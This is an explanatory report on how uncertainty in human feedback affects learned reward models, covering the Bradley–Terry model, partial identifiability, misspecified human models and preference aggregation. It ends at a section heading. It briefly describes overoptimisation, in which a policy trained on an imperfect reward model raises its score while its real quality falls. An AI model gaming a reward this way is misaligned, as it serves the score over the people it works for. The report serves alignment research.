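# Interaction uncertainty in human feedback and its effect on learned reward models

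## What feedback tells a learning system, and where the uncertainty comes from

Many AI systems learn part of what they should do from people's reactions. For example, a user might press thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a chatbot's answer, a paid rater might pick the better of two answers, or a worker might push a robot's arm away from a shelf. Developers use this feedback to build a reward model, a learned function that scores behaviour by how well it appears to match what people want. They then train the chatbot or robot to score highly. The feedback contains mistakes, and several different goals could often explain it. Interaction uncertainty is the uncertainty about a person's intention that remains after a system observes their feedback.

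Suppose a user asks a chatbot about the side effects of a medicine and gives the answer a thumbs-down. The answer may have been false, or it may have been true but too long, wrong in tone, or a response to a question the user didn't mean to ask. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a test built from the logs of a Chinese AI assistant, lists all four problems among the apparent reasons for negative feedback. In ChatGPT, the thumbs-down button is also the first step in reporting a safety or legal concern, according to an OpenAI help page. Less direct signals are no easier to interpret. *UXBench* points out that a user who shares an answer may like it or may want to complain about it to someone else.

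### What the term means

Researchers have not settled on one meaning for "interaction uncertainty". *Characterizing Interaction Uncertainty in Human-Machine Teams* (2024) applies the phrase to two-way communication between people and machine teammates. In *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation*, Zhang, Yue and He (2026) use it for the unpredictability that arises when people and software influence one another, which they consider irreducible. For example, a cardiologist and a diagnostic program may reach a joint conclusion that an observer could not have predicted from the actions of either one. A survey, *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), uses the category "human interaction uncertainty" for variation in users' behaviour, intent and preferences. This report uses the term more narrowly, for uncertainty in communication from the person to the learning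 system. Asking the person another question can remove some of this uncertainty.

In *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026) criticise roboticists for using these three terms inconsistently, and they distinguish them with household instructions. Uncertainty is incomplete knowledge, as when a robot must fetch a toy car from under a table but cannot see whether the car is there. Vagueness is the lack of a sharp boundary, as in "clean this table thoroughly". An instruction is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct readings, like "pick up the apple" when several apples lie on the table. The same distinctions apply to feedback. The bare thumbs-down is ambiguous, and the comment "too long" would be vague, since it sets no word limit. In reward learning, feedback is ambiguous when several different goals explain it equally well.

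Probability can measure the remaining uncertainty. Suppose the answer has exactly one of the four faults in the example, all four are equally common, and each leads the user to press the button equally often. Bayes' rule then gives each fault a probability of 25% after the press. The press is evidence that something went wrong, but it doesn't help identify which fault occurred. A follow-up message asking for a shorter answer would move most of the probability to length. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly treats reward as a hidden quantity with a probability distribution, and warns that maximising the average predicted reward is not enough when the spread around that average is large.

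### From feedback to behaviour

Developers turn to feedback because they can rarely write down what they want as a formula. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask what a suitable formula would be for a household robot or for a car in a busy city. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people's judgments take the formula's place. The procedure has four steps:

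1. Collect feedback on examples of behaviour.
2. Assume a human model, that is, a rule for how a person's goals produce the feedback they give.
3. Fit a reward model, usually a neural network, so that under the assumed rule the observed feedback becomes as probable as possible.
4. Train a policy, the rule that chooses behaviour, to score well on the reward model.

Many systems repeat the cycle, with new behaviour to judge each time. Because the reward model is separate, engineers can test it on its own and use it to score any amount of behaviour that no person has looked at. Its errors can therefore spread well beyond the examples people judged, and a policy that trains too hard on an imperfect reward model can score higher while its real quality falls, which is called overoptimisation.

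Most of the difficulty arises in step 2. A click log does not record why people clicked, so the designer has to make an assumption about their reasons, and different assumptions can produce different reward models from the same log.

### Forms of feedback

*Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) distinguishes instructive feedback, which shows a system what to do, from evaluative feedback, which only indicates how well it is doing. Demonstrations and corrections are instructive, while comparisons, ratings, praise and blame are evaluative. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes nearly all of these as a person choosing one option from a set because it leads to higher reward, allowing for some noise. To use a new form of feedback, a designer has to specify the options and the behaviour each one stands for. The table follows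 this scheme, except in the row for ratings.

| Form | What the person does | What they could have done instead | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Picks one of two answers or movements | Picked the other | The chosen item has the higher reward |
| Rating | Gives one item a score | Given any other score | The score is an estimate of the item's reward |
| Praise or blame | Says "good" or "bad", or presses a thumb button | Given the opposite verdict | The behaviour was better, or worse, than the person expected |
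| Correction | Pushes the robot's arm | Pushed it in any other way, or not at all | The corrected movement beats what the other pushes would have produced |
| Demonstration | Performs the task | Performed it in any other way | The demonstrated way is close to the best |

The options in a comparison are known, but when someone gives a demonstration or pushes the robot, the designer has to guess what else the person could have done. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead the system to infer the wrong reward. For example, a person who guides a robot along a clumsy path may have been unable to guide it along a smoother one.

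Kaufmann and colleagues describe two older methods, TAMER and COACH, that use different human models to interpret the same praise. TAMER treats "good" as an estimate of how much reward the action will eventually bring if the system acts well from then on, whereas COACH treats it as a measure of how much the action improves on what the system currently tends to do. If a trainer praises a robot less and less as it gets better at a task, the decline is what COACH's assumption predicts, but under TAMER's assumption the action appears to have become worse.

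### The Bradley–Terry model

For comparisons, the standard human model is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers item A to item B when the items have rewards r_A and r_B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The choice probabilities depend only on the gap between the two rewards. With a gap of 0, the person is equally likely to choose either item. With a gap of 1, they choose the better item 73% of the time, rising to 88% with a gap of 2 and 95% with a gap of 3. One way to derive the formula exactly is to assume that the person perceives each item's reward with a random disturbance, which follows a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, and picks the item whose reward seems higher at that moment.

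Fitting infers rewards from people's choices. For each comparison, the training program computes a loss, −ln P, where P is the probability that the current reward model gives to the choice the person made. The loss is 0.69 if the model scores both items equally, 0.13 if it scores the chosen item higher by 2, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen item lower by 2. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total loss, which raises the scores of chosen items and lowers those of rejected ones. The adjustment is largest for comparisons where the model gave the person's choice the lowest probability.

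The size of the fitted gap depends on how much the labels disagree. If 73 of 100 labels favour A, the total loss is lowest at a gap of about 1, because the formula gives 73% at that gap. If all 100 favour A, the loss keeps falling however wide the gap grows, so developers have to add a penalty to limit it. In practice most pairs have few labels, often just one, and the network estimates gaps by pooling labels from similar pairs.

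Because of this dependence on disagreement, no number of comparisons can separate a weak preference that someone reports reliably from a strong one that they report carelessly. Jeon and colleagues include in their general formula a rationality coefficient, β, which multiplies the rewards. A high β describes a person who nearly always picks the better item, and a β of zero describes one who chooses at random. A careful person (β = 2) who sees a reward gap of 1 between two items picks the better one 88% of the time, and so does a more erratic person (β = 1) who sees a gap of 2, because the choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and the gap. Kaufmann and colleagues note that estimating β requires a calibration task in which the true reward is already known. The usual practice is to set β to 1, so that differences in reliability change the scale of the learned rewards. This doesn't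 affect the ranking of items for one person, but when a developer pools data from several people, the careful ones will appear to have stronger preferences.

The formula also predicts almost no mistakes on easy questions. At a gap of 10 it predicts one wrong choice in about 22,000, which is optimistic because people sometimes misclick. Paul Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed in 2017 that a person follows the formula in 90% of cases and chooses at random in the rest, so that even on the most obvious question the person chooses correctly only 95% of the time.

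### Where the uncertainty comes from

Several things can come between a person's goal and the feedback they give.

- Slips: a rater presses the wrong button, misreads an answer or stops concentrating late in a long session.
- Unstable opinions: people often form a preference while they are answering the question, as Kaufmann and colleagues report from psychology. The wording of the question, or the items that came before it, can then change the answer.
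- Unclear reference: a thumbs-down covers a whole answer when the complaint may concern one sentence, and "good" reaches a moving robot a moment after the movement that earned it. The cause may even be the user's own badly written prompt, a possibility that Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, set out to check.
- Expectations: a user who expected nonsense may praise a mediocre answer that would annoy someone used to better.
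- A limited view: a person who watches a robot through one camera can judge only what looks right from that angle, and a reader without the sources cannot check a confident claim.
- Differences between people: 73 votes out of 100 for A may come from 100 people who all lean slightly towards A, or from 73 who firmly want A and 27 who firmly want B.

Reward models that receive only the behaviour and the label cannot distinguish most of these sources of uncertainty. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes also giving them information about the user and the session.

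### Random and systematic error

Only some errors cancel out as data accumulate. Random errors are mistakes that favour no direction. Suppose people prefer A to B 88% of the time, a reward gap of 2, and a faulty button reverses one label in ten (a flip rate of 10%), whichever answer the person meant. The recorded share for A drops to about 80%. Chance typically shifts that figure by about four percentage points with 100 labels, and by less than half a point with 10,000. Given enough labels, A still comes out ahead at any flip rate below one half.

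A reward model fitted without accounting for the flips learns a gap of about 1.4 instead of 2, and larger gaps shrink by a larger proportion. More data will not correct this, but including the right flip rate in the human model will. The two answers still stay in the same order, which is the main reason researchers tend to regard random error as the milder problem.

Systematic error is a consistent gap between what feedback means and how the learner interprets it. Suppose the button works, but raters favor longer answers by the equivalent of one unit of reward, and a short answer is actually half a unit better than a long one. Raters will choose the long answer in about 62% of comparisons, and the fitted model will wrongly score it half a unit higher. Ten thousand labels estimate that 62% more precisely than a hundred do, so extra data only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

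This can happen without anyone making a mistake. A user who presses thumbs-down because an answer was rude has given honest feedback, but the developer's human model introduces an error if it treats every thumbs-down as a report of falsehood. This mismatch is called misspecification. Lindner and El-Assady object that most methods assume people are noisy but unbiased, which they call plainly wrong. They want human models that vary with the person and the setting and change over time. Whether an error is random or systematic can also depend on the setting. Haphazard differences in users' expectations largely average out across ratings. But if everyone's expectations rise as chatbots improve, a thumbs-up this year indicates a better answer than one last year, and a model that pools the two years will consistently underrate the newer answers.

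Feedback can be ambiguous even when it contains neither kind of error. Jeon and colleagues illustrate their scheme with a robot that must cross a room with a rug. A person compares two routes to the goal, one over the rug and one around it, and picks the one around it. This choice rules out every reward function that favours walking on the rug, but it does not show whether the person cares about reaching the goal, because both routes end there. More comparisons between routes that reach the goal would not settle this, but a comparison with a route that stops short could.

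## Theory: when feedback does not determine the goal

Some uncertainty about a person's goal, like that in the rug example, remains no matter how many comparisons of the same kind the person makes. Theorists have worked out what can be learned about a goal from unlimited feedback, and how inaccurate the inferred goal can be when the assumed model of human behavior is wrong.

### Several rewards for the same data

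Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat a source of feedback as a function f of the person's true reward function R*. For comparisons, f(R*) is the complete record of how often a person with that reward would choose each option over each other option. Unlimited data reveal f(R*) exactly, but they do no more than that. The rewards consistent with the data form the set

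{R : f(R) = f(R*)}

If the set has more than one member, the reward is only partially identifiable, and a learning program could output any of them. Let g(R) be whatever the developer wants to compute from the reward, such as the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless for that purpose if every R in the set gives the same g(R) as the true reward does.

Suppose a robot carries a cup from the kitchen to a desk, and a person compares complete trips. One candidate reward gives 10 points for arriving and subtracts 1 point per step. Another does the same but also adds 3 points when the robot enters the hall and subtracts 3 when it leaves. Every trip that enters the hall also leaves it, so each trip has the same total under both rewards, and comparing complete trips cannot distinguish them. The ambiguity is harmless because the same route is best under both.

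This is a case of potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′. Φ assigns a number to each situation (3 in the hall and 0 elsewhere), and γ is the discount factor, the weight on a reward that arrives one step later (1 in this example). Over a complete trip, all the added terms cancel except one, which depends only on the starting point. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are best.

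Other ambiguities do change the best policy. Suppose the cup can arrive on time, arrive late or spill, and the person always answers correctly that on time is better than late and late is better than spilled. Both candidates in the table fit these answers. The robot must choose between a slow route that is always late and a fast route that is equally likely to be on time or spill the cup.

| Candidate reward | On time | Late | Spilled | Average for slow route | Average for fast route |
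|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lateness is a minor fault | 10 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| Lateness is a serious fault | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The best route differs. Asking the person to choose between the two routes, with their risks, would help, but asking about the same three outcomes again would not.

A person who makes mistakes can reveal more here than one who makes none. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the person would choose "on time" over "late" 73% of the time if the first candidate were true and 99.99% of the time if the second were. Skalse and colleagues stress that telling the candidates apart this way depends on the mistakes following that exact formula and on enough repeated answers to measure the frequencies. If the person instead misclicked on 5% of all questions, the answers would reveal only the order of preference.

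An ambiguity that is harmless in the environment where the data were collected can also become harmful in another. Suppose a button takes a robot to room X half the time and to room Y half the time. Demonstrations of when to press it depend only on the average reward of the two outcomes, so rewards of 5 and 5 fit as well as 10 and 0, or −100 and 110. If the robot moves to a building where the button always leads to Y, pressing it is worth 5, 0 or 110, depending on which candidate is correct. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when the reward may depend on where an action leads, demonstrations leave it essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment responds differently. Comparisons of short stretches of behaviour can avoid the problem, because a person can compare arriving in X with arriving in Y. Combining two types of feedback helps when each rules out candidates that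 the other leaves open, but most types have similar gaps within one environment, so data from several environments are more promising.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extends this work to learners that infer rewards from demonstrations using a wrong model of the human. Skalse and Abate derive exact conditions for how far a person may depart from each standard model before the inference fails. They also note that a system can imitate someone well with the wrong reward but needs the right one to serve that person's intentions.

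### Separating goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a system could infer if it knew a person's behaviour completely but knew nothing about how rational the person was. They split behaviour into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's skills and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed behaviour if p(R) reproduces it exactly.

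Every possible reward function belongs to some compatible pair, since a planner can ignore the reward and output the observed behaviour anyway. Take a shopper who always buys chocolate ice cream and never vanilla. All of these explanations fit:

- The shopper prefers chocolate and chooses well.
- The shopper prefers vanilla and reliably does the opposite of what they want.
- The shopper has no preferences and buys chocolate by reflex.
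- The shopper's only goal is to do, at each moment, exactly what they are seen doing.

Watching the shopper in more shops does not necessarily help, because each explanation can also account for the new behaviour. Acting cautiously does not protect the system either, because whatever policy it follows, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this result from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues.

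Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help much, as Armstrong and Mindermann show by measuring simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. The reflex explanation needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. The self-defeating shopper explanation is the sensible one with two minus signs added, (−p, −R), so it is almost as short. They also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation most people would accept is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the strength of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine, and a full explanation would have to include that difference.

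One objection to the unproved step is that a sensible explanation may be long and still be the shortest way to reproduce the behaviour. If people pursue goals imperfectly, the shortest program that generates their behaviour may contain those goals. Another objection is that the same argument would seem to show that simplicity cannot identify laws of physics. A "law" that merely lists every event in history fits all observations, yet physicists find useful laws by looking for simple ones. A defender can answer that physicists mainly want predictions, whereas all the compatible pairs predict the same behaviour and differ only in which choices count as mistakes. The behaviour can be reproduced without settling that question, so settling it probably takes extra information. A strict preference for the shortest program might still rule out the self-defeating shopper, but only by a few symbols,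 and that margin could depend on the programming language.

A learner still needs some assumption about how goals lead to behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and think a small number may be enough, since people judge one another's preferences all the time and often agree. Developers who fit the Bradley–Terry model already make one when they assume that people pick the better option more than half the time, which rules out the self-defeating shopper. Learning the rest from data has proved hard. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's systematic biases instead of specifying them in advance, and ran into significant practical difficulties, according to Skalse and Abate.

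### How far a slightly wrong human model can mislead

No human model will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct one gives a nearly correct reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied this for demonstrations. They set ambiguity aside by assuming that the correct human model would identify a single reward. Their results use the following notation:

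- θ is a list of numbers that fixes the reward function, such as the value of reaching a goal. The true list is θ*, and the learner infers θ̃.
- π*(a | s; θ) is the probability that the person takes action a in situation s when the reward is θ.
- π̃(a | s; θ) is the probability that the human model gives to the same action.
- ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² is the squared reward error, the sum of the squared differences between the two lists.
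- D_KL(π* ‖ π̃) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(π*/π̃) over the actions the person takes. It is zero when the model is exact. If a person picks the better of two actions 73% of the time and the model predicts 88%, the divergence is about 0.08.

Their Theorem 2 applies to any task with a continuous range of actions, any human model and any set of demonstrations. However small a divergence from the model one allows, there is a possible person who stays within it in every situation, whose most likely actions are the ones in the data, and whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. The theorem puts the squared error above half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. That figure is too high in some cases, since an estimate in the middle of a one-dimensional range has a squared error of at most a quarter of that squared distance. The error is still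 about as large as the range permits.

Hong and colleagues' example resembles a dial with settings from 0 to 1. The person gains most from high settings when θ is near 1 and from low settings when θ is near 0. The learner sees a single choice near the top of the dial and infers that θ is close to 1. But if this person benefits from low settings, they overrate a sliver of the dial around the observed choice by a factor of a billion, and behave as the model predicts everywhere else. The sliver can be arbitrarily thin, so the divergence from the model can be arbitrarily small, yet the true θ is close to 0. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice, since the bias has to be exactly where the data fall.

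Theorem 3 is the good news. It requires both the person's behaviour and the human model to be strongly log-concave in θ. This means that, for each action, a graph of its log-probability against θ curves downward everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. Then

E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) · E_{s∼w*}[D_KL(π*(· | s; θ*) ‖ π̃(· | s; θ*))]

The left side is the squared reward error averaged over the datasets the person might produce. On the right, w* describes how often the person visits each situation, so the divergence counts most in common situations. The dot stands for all the available actions.

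With plenty of data, the learner chooses θ̃ because, under its human model, θ̃ gives the observed actions a higher average log-probability than θ* does. That advantage cannot exceed the divergence, because no model can predict the person better on average than the person's own probabilities do. The advantage must also be at least c/2 times the squared error, because the graph curves downward from its peak at θ̃. The expected squared error is therefore at most 2/c times the average divergence. If c is 0.5 and the average divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, which is a typical error of 0.2. If c is 0.05, the limit on the expected squared error rises to 0.4.

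For a single Bradley–Terry comparison, with θ as the gap between two rewards, the curvature is P(1 − P), where P is the probability of choosing the better item. It is 0.25 at a gap of 0 and about 0.007 at a gap of 5. A developer who allows gaps that large must use the smaller value for c, which raises 2/c from 8 to about 300. The guarantee is weakest when people's choices are nearly certain, because large differences in reward then barely change what they choose.

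Log-concavity fails when an action becomes less attractive as θ rises and then more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give an example on a three-by-three grid, where moving up is best if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. If the person moves up, θ could be in either range, and a small error in the human model could lead the learner to infer the wrong one. Log-concavity also fails for the biased dial user, because their behaviour changes abruptly when θ crosses a threshold.

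The bound can be very loose. For a person with mistaken beliefs about where actions lead, Hong and colleagues show that the divergence is at most 2|A|R_max/(1 − γ)² times the size of the mistake, where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest reward. In their grid experiments, with five actions, rewards of at least 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, the multiplier is at least 75,000, although the unknown reward could only lie between 1 and 4. The experiments give better evidence that small errors stay small. The simulated people underestimated how often they would slip, gave too little weight to later rewards, or were still learning the task, and the reward error grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

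The team also recorded 10 people playing a moon-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner that assumed they were near-perfect pilots inferred the wrong position for the landing pad, and its error shrank steadily as its human model came closer to imitating the real players. This is encouraging, but the reward being learned was a single number, the position of the pad.

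### Known and unknown biases

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found a more pessimistic result about incorrect human models and a surprising one about correct models. They simulated people with different biases by changing one part of a perfect planner's calculation. Some were short-sighted, some overrated their control over chance, and some expected good luck. A learner then inferred each person's reward using either the correct model of the bias or the standard assumption of noisy rationality, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to any number of options.

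When the learner knew the bias, irrational people were often more informative than perfectly rational ones. In a set of small random tasks, this happened for at least one strength of every type of bias except one modelled on loss aversion. A driving simulation shows why. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever their preferred speed, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead also merged if they cared little about speed, but left the road to overtake if they cared a lot. Watching these short-sighted drivers was about as useful as narrowing the four candidate rewards down to two.

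When the learner wrongly assumed noisy rationality, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour. Suppose a person walks to a small nearby reward because they cannot plan far enough ahead to reach a larger, more distant one. The learner assumes they considered both and infers that the distant reward cannot be much better. Further observations of the same habit make it more confident in this wrong conclusion.

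This is consistent with the result of Hong and colleagues, whose bound rises with the divergence, because treating a short-sighted person as a good planner can be a large error. The two groups also used different measures. Chan and colleagues scored the probability that the learner assigned to the true reward, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, while Hong and colleagues used squared distance, which is limited by the range of candidates. The two groups agree on the value of approximate models. Chan and colleagues found that a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. They simulated all the people in their experiments because they would have had no independent access to the true reward of real people.

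A simpler fix is to keep noisy rationality but adjust the rationality coefficient β. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022) reports, from simulations and a user study, that overestimating β can severely damage reward learning. Estimating β from data for each type of feedback improved the results, even for people with systematic biases. A lower β makes the learner treat each choice as weaker evidence, which limits its overconfidence but does not remove the underlying bias.

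### Options the person never considered

A system that correctly models how people choose can still infer the wrong preferences if it is wrong about which options they were choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper buying peanuts. The shop has an expensive pack with flashy packaging and a cheaper, plainer pack with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy one and buys it. A robot that believes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

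This false evidence can be strong. Suppose the robot initially considers it equally likely that the shopper values the plain pack 2 units more or 2 units less than the flashy one. By Bayes' rule, the probability it assigns to a preference for the flashy pack rises to 88% after one purchase and to more than 99.99% after five. With the correct set of options, which contains a single pack, the purchases provide no evidence about packaging, and the probability stays at 50%.

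Freedman and colleagues tested several such errors in simulated grids where a robot had to reach a goal and avoid lava. They measured regret, the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. The median regret was zero for every type of error, so most mistakes did no harm, but the average regret differed widely between types.

| Relation between the assumed and the real options | Could the person choose the best option? | Mean regret |
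|---|---|---|
| The robot assumed too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| The robot assumed too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| The sets overlapped only partly | Yes | −0.001 |
| The robot assumed too many | No | 0.23 |
| The sets overlapped only partly | No | 2.06 |

In the worst type, regret reached 24.7 in one of the 24 trials. With this type, the person's choice can be the worst option in the set the robot assumes, which reverses the inference. In one example, a person could demonstrate only two bad paths and picked the one that crossed slightly less lava. The robot assumed that shorter paths with less lava had been available, so it inferred that the person liked both lava and longer paths.

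Errors can also cancel out. Freedman and colleagues prove that expected regret is zero if the person would give the same feedback with either set of options and the robot is equally likely to mistake each set for the other. They suggest that designers lean towards assuming too many options, since this makes the worst type of error less likely. But relying on that advice is risky, because the robot in the peanut shopper example went wrong by assuming too many.

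### Feedback from people who disagree

Comparisons avoid this problem because their options are known, but they have a different problem when the labels come from many people. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, define hidden context as anything that influences a person's answer but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the person is or which instructions they received. They prove that when there is hidden context, a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, a finite set of options and pairs drawn uniformly at random.

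Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers A over B over C, and 45% rank them B over C over A.

| Answer | Win rate against A | Win rate against B | Win rate against C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 1.10 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 1.45 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.45 |

The reward model gives B the top score, although most people prefer A to B. This happens because fitting chooses scores that make each answer's predicted win rates add up to its observed total. Here, those scores put B about 0.53 above A, so the model predicts that 63% of people prefer B to A, when only 45% do.

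The order of A and B also depends on C. If raters compared only A and B, A would rank higher. With all three answers in the data, A ranks above B only if the developer shows the A–B pair more than 4.5 times as often as each of the other pairs. A reward model's ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers are in the dataset.

This outcome isn't necessarily bad, because A is the last choice of 45% of raters and B is nobody's last choice. But A beats each rival head to head, which makes it the Condorcet winner, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to select such winners among the known defects of Borda-like rules. Which answer serves people better on average depends on how strongly they feel, which rankings do not record.

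Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a college-admissions chatbot that can mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 0.5 units from reading about a grant they cannot get, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grant is worth 1.6 units per user on average, but users prefer the response without it in 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. If low-income users gained only 1 unit, the comparisons would be the same, but the average would be −0.2 and leaving the grant out would be right. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method that uses only such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average benefit.

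The ranking is still correct when hidden context acts like ordinary noise, with the same spread for every option and independent between options. This supports the view that random error is the milder problem, but disagreement that affects some answers more than others does not count as random in this sense.

Borda counting also rewards dishonesty. If the 55% who favour A falsely ranked B last, B's total would fall to 0.90 and C's would rise to 1.00, and A would win with 1.10.

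In a simulation, the learned scores followed the Borda count closely and departed from the average benefit, as the theory predicts. A second experiment trained language-based reward models on a public dataset in which some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The models' input did not show which question a rater had answered. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers, a model trained only on the harmlessness labels preferred the harmful answer in 3.7% of cases, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on both sets of labels. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, with 49.5% accuracy against 68.2% for the combined model. Many ways of averaging two goals would produce a similar compromise, so the experiment is better evidence that hidden context does harm than that Borda counting is the cause.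 The paper's proposed remedy is a reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each answer.

Real chatbot training also departs from the proof's conditions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites an objection by Dai and Fleisig that elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a chatbot can produce an enormous range of related answers that shifts as the model changes during data collection. Most possible answers never appear in a comparison, so their scores depend on how the network generalises from the ones that do.

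## Theory: how a misread judgment becomes a harmful goal

A reward model affects people only through the policy that developers train on it. Training favours the behaviour that scores highest, so a small mistake in the reward model can lead to a large mistake in behaviour if a policy can raise its score through it. Such mistakes can come from what people expected when they judged, or from what they couldn't see. Even errors with no overall bias do damage, because choosing the highest-scoring answers tends to favour those whose scores are too high.

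### Judging a clip by what comes next

To train a robot or a game-playing agent, developers often show people two short clips of behaviour and ask which is better. The usual model of these judgments is that people add up the rewards within each clip and compare the totals. But someone comparing two clips from a chess game will look at the final positions, because neither clip shows the result of the game.

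Three main formulas describe how people score a clip. In each, the clip runs from state s_0 to state s_T, and taking action a_t in state s_t at step t earns the reward r(s_t, a_t).

- Partial return: Σ r(s_t, a_t). This counts only the reward inside the clip.
- Regret: V\*(s_0) − [Σ r(s_t, a_t) + V\*(s_T)]. V\*(s) is the total reward that a perfect policy would collect from situation s onwards, so regret measures how much the clip loses compared with the best possible behaviour.
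- Bootstrapped return: Σ r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T). V is the person's own estimate of the reward still to come, which may be wrong.

The probability of preferring one clip to another then follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with these scores in place of rewards and a minus sign in front of regret.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposed the regret model. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that a person is equally likely to prefer either one. The regret is 0 for the first clip and 4 for the second, because the robot has wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them. When outcomes are random, regret averages over an action's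 possible outcomes, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a poor choice even if the ticket wins.

Knox and colleagues proved that if people choose by regret, unlimited comparisons identify a reward function with the same optimal policies as the real one. A clip has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal, so the top-ranked clips reveal the best actions in every situation. The proof allows for mistakes, as long as people choose the lower-regret clip more than half the time. For partial return, the same guarantee fails in three cases:

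- People make no mistakes. As with the cup that could arrive late or spill, a perfectly reliable ranking of outcomes does not show whether a risk is worth taking.
- The task can end at different times. Adding 2 points to every step changes no comparison between clips of equal length. In the robot's task, however, it turns a loss of 1 per step into a gain of 1, and the best policy is then never to reach the goal.
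- Each clip has only one step. The comparisons then contain no information about the discount factor, which often affects the best policy.

The team also collected preferences from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who compared clips from a delivery game. The regret model predicted their choices better than the partial return model and led to policies that served the intended goal better.

The regret proof assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example in which they can't. A person wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right side of a grid, and wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right. They therefore prefer a clip in which the robot heads left. A learner that uses the regret model, and knows that the grid does not wrap around, infers that there is a large reward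 at the left edge.

The bootstrapped-return model avoids this by fitting two functions at once, r for the person's goals and V for their expectations. The two can be distinguished from the data because r counts at every step and V only at the end of the clip. In this example, V captures the mistaken belief about the left edge, and the developer trains the robot on r alone. Marklund and Van Roy prove that if a pair (r, V) reproduces all of a person's comparisons, then r ranks long-run futures as the person would. They assume that some reward function describes the person's long-run preferences, and that the person imagines a future, even a wrong one, in which the effects of the starting point eventually fade.

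The table gives their results for unlimited data. "Not always" means that the learned reward can conflict with the person's goal.

| How the person chooses | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| By partial return | Correct | Not always | Correct |
| By regret | Correct if the person's beliefs are | Correct if the person's beliefs are | Correct if the person's beliefs are |
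| By bootstrapped return | Not always | Not always | Correct |

The extra flexibility requires a lot of data. In a simulation on a grid of 25 cells, the learner recovered the same reward from two people with the same goal and different beliefs, but it needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Comparing clips that end in the same place sped this up, because the expectations then cancel out. Developers can also change the question by showing people what happened after the clip or training them to judge by a particular formula.

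### When a means scores like an end

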